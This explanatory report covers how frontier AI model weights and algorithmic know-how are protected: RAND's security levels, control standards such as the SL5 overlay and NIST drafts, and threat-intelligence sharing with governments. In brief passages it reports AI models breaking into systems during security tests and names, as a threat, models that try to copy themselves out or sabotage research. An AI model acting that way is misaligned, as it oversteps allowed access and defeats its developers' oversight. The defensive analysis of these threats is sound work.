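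The figure of 18,000 does not translate into a security level, because it could mean either that the systems were poorly secured or that the search was unusually thorough. Amodei said it was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry.

### Developers' own frameworks

The voluntary frameworks that RAND cited in 2024 included Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Like RAND, such frameworks often define their levels by the attackers that a model should be safe from, so their levels can be roughly translated into RAND's. For example, Bengio and colleagues reported that some developers had committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which are the attackers that RAND's SL3 covers.

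A framework is meant to settle how much protection a model needs, given what it can do. RAND left that question open and described what each level of protection would involve. It found at the time that the frameworks had not yet set out concrete plans for security measures, and it offered its benchmarks as a rough blueprint. A promise such as "a model with this capability gets SL3" needs both a framework to assign the level and a definition of what SL3 requires.

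Comparing a developer's commitments with RAND's security levels can mislead when both use the same word for different people. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had a separate category for "sophisticated insiders", people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. RAND made no such distinction in defining SL3, and its insider measures most need to cover these people. A developer could exclude sophisticated insiders from a promise about insiders, keep that promise, and still not meet SL3.

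The frameworks also change more often than the scale. In August, Anthropic listed several changes to its policy since its previous risk report, including new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and AI that helps develop biological and chemical weapons. If a threshold changes, the same model may need a different level of security. Anyone comparing a company's promise with RAND's levels should therefore say which version of the promise they mean.

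### From weights to know-how

RAND extended the scale in 2026 to cover algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker, and identified 44 attack vectors. They renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5 (W for weights) to distinguish them from the new ones, and the December ratings concerned weights.

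Know-how is worth stealing because it substitutes for computing power. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, for the language models they considered. At that rate:

saving in computing = 2^(months of progress ÷ 8)

Two years of progress would cut the computing needed to train an equally good model by a factor of eight (2³). A rival that stole everything a leading developer had learned in that time could, in principle, make the same saving. A single stolen idea would save much less, and the trend may not have continued, but the estimate shows why a developer might worry about losing know-how even if its weights are safe.

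Protecting know-how is harder, mainly because it is small and exists in many places at once. A written description of a new training method might be only 100,000 bytes. Under the limit on outgoing data that would hold back a 2-terabyte model for 23 days, it could leave in a tenth of a second. The thief may not need a network at all, since an employee can explain the idea over dinner, leave it on a screen, or take it to another company by changing jobs. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human methods as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. Some leaks need no attacker, as when a researcher says too much at a conference.

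The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information so that few people know all of it. OpenAI has done this, calling it "information tenting", according to Babel's *FT*. While developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, the company told staff on the project to check that colleagues were also in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in shared offices. This greatly reduced the number of people who could see new algorithms. It must also have made it harder for researchers to help each other, which is often how they get ideas.

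The lower insight levels require little beyond ordinary good practice. For ISL4 and ISL5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list shielded facilities, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. These measures affect people much more than the equivalent measures for weights do. They could also affect some people unfairly. Babel noted concern about growing xenophobia at US technology companies, which employ many skilled people of Asian origin.

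A company can aim for different levels on the two scales. It might want WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its know-how if it thinks attackers mostly want the weights. But it cannot protect its know-how without also protecting its weights, because someone who has a model's weights can work out some of the techniques behind it. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat an insight level as an addition to an appropriate level of weight security.

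### Hard cases

A company could have excellent defences against hackers and almost none against its own staff. It might stop every criminal gang that tries to break in, but it would not be at SL3, because RAND's benchmark for that level includes measures against both gangs and insiders. On a strict reading, the company is at SL2, the same level as one that is weak against both. Reporting the two threats separately would be more informative, because a single number hides this difference.

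If the company lacks defences against insiders, it is probably also overrating its security against hackers. A hacker who steals an employee's password looks like that employee to the company's systems, and RAND notes that defences against insiders also help against outsiders who pose as insiders.

Weights held at several sites are only as secure as the least secure site. If a developer keeps one copy in its own SL4 data centre and another with a cloud provider at SL2, the weights are at SL2, since a thief will go to the cloud provider. RAND considered five settings in which a model needs protection, including a customer's own premises, so a rating should specify which of these it covers.

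Storing copies of the weights at several sites is riskier than storing them at one, even if every site is equally secure. If each of five sites has a 90 percent chance of stopping an attacker, and the chances are independent, the chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. The developer could reasonably say that each site would "likely thwart" the attacker, but could barely say so of all five together. RAND therefore recommends that, from SL2 upwards, companies confine copies to a limited number of monitored systems.

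The people at these sites matter too. An executive at a cloud company might be able to order access to the machines that hold a developer's weights. The developer may class that executive as a supplier rather than an insider and apply different safeguards, but a theft by either would be just as damaging. The developer's security also depends on how its partners configure their systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces three break-ins by its models during security tests to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. RAND includes incorrect configuration among its 38 routes to the weights.

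Suppose two assessors inspect the same company and find that 60 people have authorised access to the weights. One thinks weights cannot be secure unless that number is in the low tens, and the other thinks such a cut is unnecessary. RAND's experts were divided in this way. The assessors agree on the facts but assign different levels, and a third assessor would not help much. Someone could settle a dispute over whether the number was 60 or 600 by counting, but this dispute is about how much access matters. Readers would learn more if both assessors published the number alongside the level they assigned, because they could then see what the disagreement is about.

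A practice attack can settle some arguments about whether a company's defenses work. If a hired team steals the weights, the company is not at the security level it claimed, whatever protections it has installed. If the team fails, the company has some evidence that it can stop attackers of roughly that team's ability, but little evidence about stronger ones.

### Can a file in daily use be safe from a state?

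The top of the scale is meant to protect against the most capable states, and some specialists think this is more than developers can deliver. A developer cannot lock away the weights of a commercial model, because the model needs them every time a customer asks a question. The machines that hold them are also connected, directly or indirectly, to the internet. Some of the experts RAND interviewed even argued that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation.

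RAND accepted part of this. Its SL5 benchmark calls for keeping weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use, and RAND said serving customers at SL5 would need more research and development. As of 2024, then, a developer could not both sell access to a model and protect it at SL5.

But using a file does not require the freedom to copy it. Most work with weights needs only the model's answers, which is why RAND emphasizes interfaces that return nothing else. If a developer could build the SL5 device that RAND proposed, people could use a model constantly while its weights stayed inside the device. A state might still break the device, but it would have to defeat a small piece of hardware that specialists had examined closely, which is harder than finding one mistake in a large company's network.

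A defence can also be worth having if it only makes theft more demanding. To steal from a company at SL4, a leading state would have to use one of its few top-priority operations, which it might prefer to use elsewhere. This is a good argument for SL4, but it is weaker if a frontier model is among the few things the state wants most, which is quite possible.

The experts also disagreed in the other direction, with some believing that the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker. This is hard to settle because few people outside the leading states know what a top-priority operation can do, and those states have no reason to demonstrate it. "State-proof" is therefore a bad description of any system, but a company could at least argue that its system is likely to stop most standard state operations, which is what SL4 means.

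### When a benchmark becomes a score

RAND wrote in 2024 that its benchmarks were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They were meant to inform security teams' decisions, and RAND expected that they would need correcting. By December 2026, Daily Sabah was calling the scale a "widely accepted set of standards". People had begun to use the benchmarks to grade companies in public, although RAND had not turned them into requirements.

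A security team that uses the benchmark privately has good reason to be honest, since it wants to find the gaps. Once customers and legislators can see the result, the company also wants it to look good, and the cheapest way to achieve that may be to install the listed measures. It will tend to start with those that are easiest to show an inspector, and it might put off a useful but unlisted defence because it would get no credit for adding it.

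Public scores still have advantages. Outsiders can't see most security spending, so a company that spends more than its rivals gains little from it. A score would let customers and investors notice the extra spending. Scores also give critics something specific to argue about. Rosen could say in a few words what she thought was wrong, and Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". RAND had thanked both Neuberger and Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, among the experts who contributed to the scale.

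RAND's levels do not set a target, so a score alone does not show whether a developer's security is adequate. SL3 would be more than enough for a model that can do little harm, but inadequate for one that a hostile state could use as a weapon. "Only SL3" is a criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic because Rosen and others believe that these companies' models need protection from states, which is a belief about the models rather than the companies' security.

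Scores also go out of date. As AI makes attackers more capable, a company could keep all its defences and still drop a level. The benchmark dates from 2024, so a company that meets the SL3 list in 2026 may be safe only from criminals as capable as those of 2024.

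## Turning the scale into a standard

RAND's benchmarks list the kinds of measures each security level needs, but often don't specify how much of each is required. In 2024, for example, RAND urged frontier developers to reduce the number of people authorised to use the weights, but didn't set a target that engineers could work towards and inspectors could check.

A control standard is meant to fix this. It is an agreed list of specific safeguards, called controls, worded so that engineers know what to build and assessors know what to look for. Instead of specifying a number, a good control might require the company to set its own limit, justify it and keep a record of who has access. Assessors may still disagree about whether the limit is low enough, but they should be able to agree on whether the company kept to it.

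### NIST's catalogue and its overlays

The two most detailed standards for protecting model weights start from NIST's Special Publication 800-53 (SP 800-53), the US government's catalogue of security controls. The catalogue sorts controls into families, such as access control and personnel security, and gives each control a code. Control AC-3(2), for example, reads "Enforce dual authorization for", followed by a blank where the organisation lists the relevant commands or actions. NIST adds a short discussion of what the control is for and what could go wrong.

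An overlay is a version of the catalogue adapted to one use. It selects the controls that matter for that use, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance, while the original controls stay in force. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) adapts the catalogue to supercomputers. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) chose the same format for the highest of RAND's levels. They argue that high-security organisations already trust the catalogue and that companies already using it can easily adopt an overlay. An overlay also shows only what is new, so an experienced security team has much less to read.

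The meaning of a claim to comply with an overlay depends heavily on how its blanks are filled in. Thiergart and colleagues filled in the one for entrance vestibules, requiring them at every entry and exit point of a company's protected areas. They left the one in AC-3(2) to the company, with guidance to concentrate on operations that involve the weights or the keys protecting them. A company could require two people's approval for a single command, such as deleting the weights, and let any employee copy them alone. A competent assessor would object, but a customer who saw only the word "compliant" couldn't tell.

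### RAND's 262 controls for SL3

In August 2026 RAND turned one level of its scale into a list of this kind. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) contains 262 controls adapted from SP 800-53 and meant to protect weights from organised criminals and insiders. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls for developers to introduce in stages over six to 12 months.

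The 31 vectors do not match RAND's 2024 table, in which 29 vectors scored above 1 for OC3 and only 13 scored 4 or 5. RAND has presumably rescored or redefined some of them since. The new list has about eight controls per vector, although one control can help against several vectors.

A company starting from nothing would have to add about five controls a week to finish in a year, or about ten a week to finish in six months. Few frontier developers start from nothing, and a single access management system could satisfy many controls at once. The timetable is also close to RAND's 2024 judgement that seven priority measures for protecting weights were feasible within a year but not widely used.

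It also affects how to read the December 2026 ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that began work on the day RAND published its controls would have finished in late February 2027 at the earliest. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the assessors used the new list or the 2024 benchmark. If they used the new list, a rating just below SL3 in early December might describe a company that was on schedule. If they used the 2024 benchmark, the company had had more than two years to meet it.

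### One control, from attack to evidence

Bribery scores 4 for OC3 in RAND's 2024 table, which means a 60 to 80 percent chance of success. One of RAND's countermeasures is the SL3 rule that two people must approve any sensitive use of the weights, and AC-3(2) is the matching control in the catalogue. If a bribed employee asks to copy the weights, the system blocks the request until a second authorised person approves it.

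Some invented figures show how much this could help. Suppose 60 people have the authority to approve a copy, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of accepting a bribe:

chance that at least one accepts = 1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45 percent

chance that at least two accept = 1 − 0.99⁶⁰ − (60 × 0.01 × 0.99⁵⁹) ≈ 12 percent

The rule cuts the gang's chances by almost three-quarters, to 12 percent, but that is still high for a model that could endanger people. Two bribed employees can choose each other if staff pick their own second approver. The system should therefore pick the second approver at random, which lowers the chance of selecting the other bribed employee to 1 in 59. An approver who refuses may also expose the first employee. NIST recommends that organisations consider rotating these duties for much the same reason.

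Thiergart and colleagues make the control stricter for SL5. At least one of the two approvers for any operation on the weights must be a custodian, a member of the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The company must also enforce the rule by technical means rather than trusting people to follow it. For example, it could split a cryptographic key between two people so that neither can unlock the weights alone.

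To check that the control is in place, an assessor could reasonably ask for:

- the company's list of actions that need two approvals, to compare with every action that can actually copy or move the weights
- the settings or key arrangements that enforce the rule
- a live test, in which one authorised person tries to copy the weights alone and fails
- several months of approval records, showing who approved what and how long they took
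- the procedure for emergencies, including who can override the rule and how often anyone has

The approval records are the most revealing item. They could show, for example, that a manager approved 400 requests in about three seconds each and so was not reading them. The settings alone would not reveal this. Even good records cannot show that two careful approvers have both taken bribes, so the standard also needs controls such as vetting and limits on outgoing data.

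Not every published control is this easy to check. A separate RAND table of controls for model weights gives each one an identifier, the threats it reduces and the reason for it. The reasons help an engineer decide what to do first. But the first entry combines two requirements, encrypting the weights and restricting access to authorised personnel, and a company could meet one without the other. Each company can also decide for itself who counts as authorised.

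### Preparing for SL5 years in advance

The Security Level 5 Task Force, a project of the US non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, produced the SL5 standard. The task force began work in March 2025, and Thiergart, Tzfati and four co-authors published version 0.1 a year later. About 100 people from frontier developers, government and data-centre companies took part in a technical group, while security leaders from the industry gave direction. The acknowledgements name senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, so the authors did consult people who would have to carry out the work. They note, however, that contributors do not necessarily endorse the result.

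The standard covers ten of the catalogue's control families:

| Control family | Example of what the SL5 standard requires |
|---|---|
| Access control | Two people approve operations on the weights |
| Configuration management | Only software on an approved list runs on machines that can read the weights |
| Identification and authentication | AI chips prove their identity to each other before they exchange data |
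| Physical and environmental protection | Entrances with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind someone else |
| Programme management | An insider threat programme that brings together security, legal and personnel staff |
| Personnel security | A risk rating for every position, with vetting to match |
| System and services acquisition | Testing of software to a standard that suits an attack by a state |
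| Supply chain risk management | Lists of approved suppliers and checks for counterfeit parts |
| System and communications protection | Two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites |
| System and information integrity | AI chips run only code that carries an approved digital signature |

The authors had in mind a developer whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. They argue that such a developer earns more from using its models internally than from selling access to them. Internal use avoids much of the difficulty of protecting a file in daily use, because the SL5 network has no outside connection and its users all work for the developer. Companies that earn most of their money from customers would need a second, less protected system to serve them, and should presumably keep their most dangerous models off it.

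Inside the network, the weights sit in "weight enclaves," small groups of machines with extra protection. Each enclave occupies a single building, and a physical limit restricts how much data can leave. Anything larger has to travel on encrypted disks. This would seriously constrain developers that train one model across several sites to get around limits on power and cooling at any one site. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under their rules, and ask for evidence on whether a long-distance link could be safe enough.

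Version 0.1 deals only with measures that take years to arrange. A protected area needs shielding against stray radio signals, no wireless devices, and no windows except where safety codes require them. These features are much easier to design into a building than to add to one full of running computers. Better chip security also has to be planned early. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the computer's main processor, and commercial chip makers do not design their chips to resist physical attacks. A developer that wants better protection has to persuade a chip maker while the chip is still being designed. Staffing takes time too, since only people in the top vetting tier may enter protected areas without an escort, and they must always be in pairs. Version 0.1 leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough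 against a foreign intelligence service without a government's help.

The task force aims to let a developer reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, with everything that takes longer already in place by 2028 or 2029. Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a slightly more ambitious three to six months. This plan is sensible because SL5 is very expensive, slows down research, and may not be needed for another two years. The developer pays early for the building and the chips but puts off working in isolation.

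The plan still depends on the developer recognising the need for SL5 at least six months ahead. If a state steals the weights in month four, reaching SL5 in month six will not get them back. The developer also decides which models need SL5, so the standard cannot settle a dispute with someone who thinks a model already needs it.

A company could meet every control in version 0.1 and still be far from SL5, because the draft omits most of the ordinary controls that any high-security organisation needs. The authors plan to add these by building on the US Defense Department's existing requirements for secret information. Version 0.1 also omits measures aimed specifically at AI models that try to copy themselves out or sabotage research, though the authors expect many of the same defences to help.

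RAND's view of SL5 has changed since 2024, when it judged the level not yet possible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running models that have already been trained, and concludes that they can be built now with proven technology. The design relies on hardware that lets data travel in only one direction and on mathematical proofs that the most important components behave as intended. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and very little physical access. RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which are very different uses from a public chatbot that its developer updates every few weeks.

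### What existing standards leave out

Before anyone wrote these new controls, RAND researchers checked how far the old ones would go. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, took the 126 security measures in RAND's benchmarks for SL2 to SL4 and looked for each one in five sets of existing standards and guidance:

- SP 800-53
- ISO/IEC 27002, an international list of security controls
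- the cybersecurity performance goals of CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency
- the NSA's guidance on deploying AI systems securely
- PCI DSS, the rules for companies that handle payment cards

They found several measures with no explicit standard but published only the most critical ones, so the comparison does not show what share of the 126 lacks one. Many of the gaps concern new technology, such as confidential computing or monitoring how staff and software interact with the weights. Others concern simple but unusual measures, such as software that constantly tries to steal the company's own weights and reports whether it succeeded. An engineer could write a control for that fairly quickly.

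A few of the missing measures are hard to word in a way that an assessor could check. RAND wants companies at the higher levels to put leak prevention ahead of other goals. An assessor might look for a product launch that the company delayed for security reasons, but a company that never faced that choice would have no such delay to show. The independent layers of security that RAND wants at SL4 are also hard to count, because someone has to decide whether two barriers from the same supplier are one layer or two.

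The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) addresses a different problem. A company could faithfully follow existing controls in an AI training centre and still not get the expected protection. Ordinary security tools inspect traffic as it enters or leaves a network, but most traffic in a training centre passes between machines inside, at volumes that may be too great to inspect. Training also produces checkpoints, portable copies of the model that let work resume after a breakdown, and existing standards do not cover their protection well enough. Disconnecting the affected machines, the usual response to a suspected break-in, could interrupt a training run, and every idle hour is very expensive.

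The think tank recommends starting with NIST's set of controls for high-impact systems and recording where a training centre needs something different, which is in effect an overlay. A developer that follows SP 800-53 fully has therefore done useful work, but neither it nor its customers should assume that this makes the weights safe.

### NIST's two drafts

NIST is working on the same problem from the government's side. Its draft most relevant to weights is SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It divides a data centre's computing environment into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management, and describes the threats to them, including model theft, insiders, flaws in AI chips and attacks on the links between sites. Its recommendations include logging customers' questions and the model's answers, keeping data encrypted during use, and requiring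 human approval before a model goes into service.

The draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, buildings, power and cooling, supply chain and personnel to a related project. Those subjects take up a large part of the SL5 standard, and several of RAND's highest-scoring routes for criminals involve suppliers and staff. The recommendations are also too general to check. For example, the draft advises companies to rigorously monitor and secure the gateway through which customers reach a model, but any sensible company would say it already does this. This generality is reasonable in a document that NIST describes as groundwork for later guidelines, but the draft isn't yet a control standard.

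Guo and Tomlinson treat model distillation and model extraction as two names for the same attack. RAND scores them separately, because only extraction aims to recover the original weights. A company that reported "no model extraction" would therefore be ruling out distillation under the first definition but not under the second. NIST could still correct this in SP 800-239, which is an initial public draft whose comment period ended on 25 September 2026.

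NIST's other draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is broader and less focused on model weights. It covers securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI, and it is organised around the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. The profile applies to almost any organisation that uses AI, and Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* notes that it covers systems from language models to recommendation engines. It may be very helpful to a hospital that buys an AI tool, but a developer trying to keep a foreign intelligence service away from its weights needs much more specific guidance.

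The profile is at an even earlier stage than SP 800-239. NIST published it as a preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but the profile's published document history lists only the preliminary version. NIST is also preparing SP 800-53 overlays for AI systems, which would be closer in form to what RAND and the task force have written.

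### Naming the safeguard or naming the result

Under a prescriptive requirement, a company must install a specified safeguard, whereas under an outcome-based one it must achieve a specified result but can choose how. This difference matters most when attackers learn something new.

Suppose a prescriptive standard limits the data leaving the weight servers to 1 million bytes per second. At that rate, stealing 2 terabytes of weights takes about 23 days. If the thief first compresses the weights to a tenth of their size, the time falls to 2.3 days, and the company still complies with the standard. An outcome-based standard might instead require that nobody can remove the weights in less than 20 days. The company would then have to lower its limit to about 116,000 bytes per second.

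The outcome-based rule is better in this example but much harder to check. An assessor can check a machine's data limit in minutes. To judge whether theft would take 20 days, the assessor has to know how far a thief could compress the weights, and specialists may disagree about that. A company under commercial pressure will tend to prefer the more convenient estimate.

Mitch and colleagues give another argument for setting outcomes, based on how companies react to rules. If a government imposes a list of measures without much industry support, companies may develop what they call a "checklist mentality" and do the minimum. Companies that help write the rules may take them more seriously, but they may also write easier ones. Mitch and colleagues suggest that even a strict government scheme should leave developers some freedom in how they defend against states, because the best methods are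 still changing.

How well people understand a defence is a better guide to whether a standard should prescribe measures or set outcomes than the security level the defence belongs to. Much of the SL5 standard is highly prescriptive, even though it covers a high security level. Its rules for buildings draw on an established US government directive on rooms for handling intelligence, so its authors could specify details as small as how quickly guards must respond to an alarm. Its authors think no existing method for detecting malicious material hidden in training data is good enough against a sophisticated attacker, so there they require isolation, screening and investment in research.

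A standard could also combine the two by setting a minimum list of controls and requiring the company to withstand a practice attack by a team with a stated level of skill.

### Fast drafts and slow ones

Standards bodies usually move slowly because they want agreement, while AI developers change their systems several times a year. NIST's work on supercomputers is a rough guide to the normal pace. It published a threat analysis in 2024 and the finished overlay in May 2026. SP 800-239 is the equivalent threat analysis for AI data centres. If the overlay took as long to follow, it would appear in 2028, when the task force hopes to have SL5 within reach.

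NIST has tried to speed up standard-setting with "Zero Drafts", early versions that it writes quickly so that people have something to debate. Mitch and colleagues see a risk that such drafts will leave out some points of view, or fix a method in place before anyone knows whether it is the best one. The danger varies a good deal among the controls discussed here, because a premature rule about logging costs little to correct, while one about buildings or chips could commit a company to spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the wrong thing.

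The task force dealt with this by publishing early and listing what it did not know, including whether some of its own requirements were workable. This seems right for measures with long lead times, because waiting for agreement could use up the time needed to build them. But "SL5 standard" currently refers to a preliminary draft by six authors, and a company should not quote it as settled.

Broad consultation also has limits. Anyone could comment on SP 800-239 for 60 days, but writing a useful comment takes expertise and time. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley encouraged companies to ask NIST for adequate flexibility over their obligations. It offers to help them do so, but consumer groups have no equivalent service. The task force consulted developers, data-centre operators, chip makers, security specialists and officials, and its published list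 of participant groups does not include the general public.

Some of the people who call for standards would also profit from them. Gekker and colleagues disclose that three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers, and that more standards could expand the company's market. Two of the three are also listed as contributors to the SL5 standard. Specialists in a small field often have such interests, and Gekker and colleagues told their peer reviewers to look for signs of bias. In any case, the specialists they consulted did not rank technical standards among the ten most important needs, although protocols for auditing AI companies came seventh.

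### Who can use which standard

Engineers get the most from a detailed overlay such as RAND's SL3 controls, particularly if it names the attack each control is meant to stop. Without that information, they cannot tell whether a cheaper substitute would stop the same attack. SP 800-239 may be more useful earlier, when a company is deciding how to lay out a new data centre.

Regulators need rules that different inspectors will apply in the same way and that a company cannot easily reinterpret. This favours prescriptive wording that leaves as little as possible unspecified. But wording alone will be out of date within a year or two, and Mitch and colleagues warn that governments may lack the expertise to keep revising it. A regulator would probably do best to combine a fixed minimum with a practice attack.

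The full list of 262 controls is too long for a buyer, such as a bank or a government department, to read, but the level alone is not enough information. The buyer needs to know which level the supplier claims, which copies of the weights the claim covers, what the supplier wrote in the most important blanks, and who checked. Large buyers can also demand a standard before the law requires one. Wiley notes that US government contractors already have to follow SP 800-53, and expects that buyers may write SP 800-239 into contracts in the same way once NIST finishes it. Mitch and colleagues sketch a scheme in which a developer whose model handles secret government data would need the equivalent of SL5, while one whose model handles personnel records could be anywhere from SL1 to SL3. However, a standard for protecting the developer's weights may do little to protect the buyer's own data.

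Citizens have the least use for a list of controls. Someone worried about a model being stolen wants to know who could steal it and how much harm they could do with it. Who could steal it is an outcome, and RAND's levels express it in a sentence anyone can understand. None of these standards covers how much harm a thief could do.

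## Sharing threat intelligence between governments and developers

To decide whether SL3 is enough for a particular model, a developer needs some idea of whether anyone is trying to steal its weights. Threat intelligence is information about actual attackers, what they want and how they work. Governments and developers each hold part of this information, and Mitch and colleagues examined how the two groups could exchange it.

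### Strategic, operational and tactical intelligence

Mitch and colleagues sort threat intelligence into three kinds, according to the decisions it can inform. The examples here are illustrative.

| Kind | What it covers | Example for an AI developer | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Attackers' aims and long-term trends | A foreign state has made the weights of US frontier models a top espionage target | Executives deciding how much to spend on security |
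| Operational | A particular campaign and its methods | A group is using false identities to apply for engineering jobs at AI companies | Managers deciding which defences to build next |
| Tactical | Details that are useful right away | The web addresses of fake login pages that are collecting staff passwords this week | Security teams |

Governments are best placed to supply strategic intelligence, because finding out what a foreign state wants often takes spies or intercepted messages. Developers can add context that agencies lack, such as a plan to build a data centre abroad.

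Governments and developers both have operational intelligence. Government agencies can follow one group across many victims. In October 2024, for example, the NSA, the FBI and CISA described how Iranian hackers were breaking into US critical infrastructure by guessing passwords on a large scale. Developers know what happened in their own break-ins and how attackers use their models.

Companies can often get tactical intelligence from their own systems or from security firms, but governments can still help. For example, CISA publishes a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are already exploiting, which helps security teams decide what to fix first.

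A single document can contain both strategic and operational intelligence. The US agencies' 2026 warning about distillation, for example, assessed Chinese companies' aims and gave advice on spotting the accounts involved.

### Too few assessments for executives

An industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the US government shares too much tactical data, which companies can often get themselves, and too few assessments that could guide executives. This was one person's view in March 2025, and the expert may not know what agencies tell other companies.

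The complaint is plausible, though, because tactical data is probably easier to release. A malicious web address could have come from a victim, a security firm or a wiretap, so sharing it reveals little about the source. But if an agency shared that a foreign leader had ordered the theft of a model's weights, the leader might work out who had talked, because only a few people might have known.

A chief executive deciding whether to delay a product while the company builds an isolated network needs to know how likely a state is to target the company with one of its few top-priority operations. A list of 500 malicious addresses won't help with that decision, though it may help a security team block a campaign.

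Sharing more of everything would not fix this. Mitch and colleagues warn that a security team with more information than it can process may miss the items that could stop an attack. They recommend starting with a conversation in which developers explain what they need and agencies explain what they can share or collect. They also suggest reviewing where threats to AI developers rank in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which guides what US intelligence agencies collect. Such a review seems sensible, since agencies can't share assessments that their analysts lacked the time or evidence to write.

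### How a tearline works

A tearline is a version of a classified report that leaves out sources and methods, so that people without a security clearance can read it. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a phishing campaign against AI developers, in which attackers send staff deceptive messages to steal passwords or install malicious software:

1. An intelligence agency writes a tearline about the campaign and sends it to a lead agency, the developers' main contact in government.
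2. The lead agency passes the tearline to the developers' security teams.
3. The teams search their systems for signs of the campaign, known as indicators of compromise.
4. They tell the lead agency what they found, even if they found nothing.
5. The lead agency combines the replies, removes the companies' names and shares the result with the intelligence agencies.
6. Developers that found signs of the campaign receive further details.

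The original report might describe an intercepted call in which a foreign intelligence officer discussed sending fake job offers to engineers at three AI companies. The tearline might contain only a warning that engineers at AI companies are receiving fake job offers, the senders' addresses and the names of the malicious attachments. A security team could search its company's email for these within hours. But it would not learn which state was responsible or whether the attackers wanted the weights, so the company's executives would learn little from the tearline.

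It may seem unnecessary for a company to report that it found nothing, but this is useful to the agency. Suppose the agency thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the attackers got into a particular developer's systems, and that a search would find a real intrusion 70 percent of the time. If the developer searches and finds nothing, and we ignore false alarms:

remaining chance of an intrusion = (0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7) ≈ 11 percent

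If the developer does not reply, the agency has to keep its estimate of the chance of an intrusion at about 30 percent, because it can't tell whether anyone searched. A search that would find only 20 percent of real intrusions, which may be more realistic against a skilled state, lowers that estimate only to about 26 percent if it finds nothing. A useful reply therefore describes what the developer searched and how far back its records go.

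### Clearances for company staff

Governments can also give some of a developer's staff security clearances so they can read the classified report itself. Mitch and colleagues note that this allows closer co-operation but limits whom those staff can tell about what they learn. Cleared staff also need access to a sensitive compartmented information facility, a secured room for classified material. Google already handles classified data, but newer developers may lack such facilities. Anthropic has called for faster clearances for people in the AI industry.

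A cleared security chief might learn that a foreign state has a secret way into one make of network equipment. The chief could order engineers to replace the equipment but could not explain why, and might have to ask uncleared executives for several million dollars on trust. Clearances probably work best for strategic intelligence, which only a few decision makers need, while tearlines are better for details that a whole security team must act on.

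### Channels between companies and government

US agencies already run several channels for sharing threat information with companies. The NSA's AI Security Center shares intelligence with defence contractors, and CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative collects incident reports, removes identifying details and passes on the lessons. Mitch and colleagues think many of these channels may not fully meet AI developers' needs, because they have traditionally served defence contractors and critical infrastructure operators, such as power and water companies.

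In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed an information sharing and analysis center for AI, or AI-ISAC. ISACs are organisations through which companies, usually in one industry, warn each other about threats. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that the AI-ISAC would be the first for a technology rather than an infrastructure sector. AI companies would probably use it to compare threats and brief the government, which could then warn others.

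Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said at the time that a draft plan was still circulating among agencies and that there was no timeline. According to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he also wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already do. There was no public sign of a launch by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the proposal. Mitch and colleagues had suggested a more modest option, a special interest group inside the IT industry's existing ISAC. They also warned that a new organisation could go unused unless developers clearly wanted it.

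In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-run non-profit, announced an agreement under which developers share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much its members tell each other, but information from a rival can be useful. OpenAI's disclosure, for example, led Anthropic to discover its own models' break-ins.

The Department of Homeland Security has also set up the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Its councils let government and industry discuss cyber and physical threats. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, ANCHOR-CI replaces a system the department had dismantled 15 months earlier. Andersen told Cybersecurity Dive before the launch that it would allow working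 groups on specific topics and include infrastructure operators that had no clear place in the old system. That could make room for AI security, but the councils exist for critical infrastructure, and a frontier developer may not qualify.

### Software flaws found by AI

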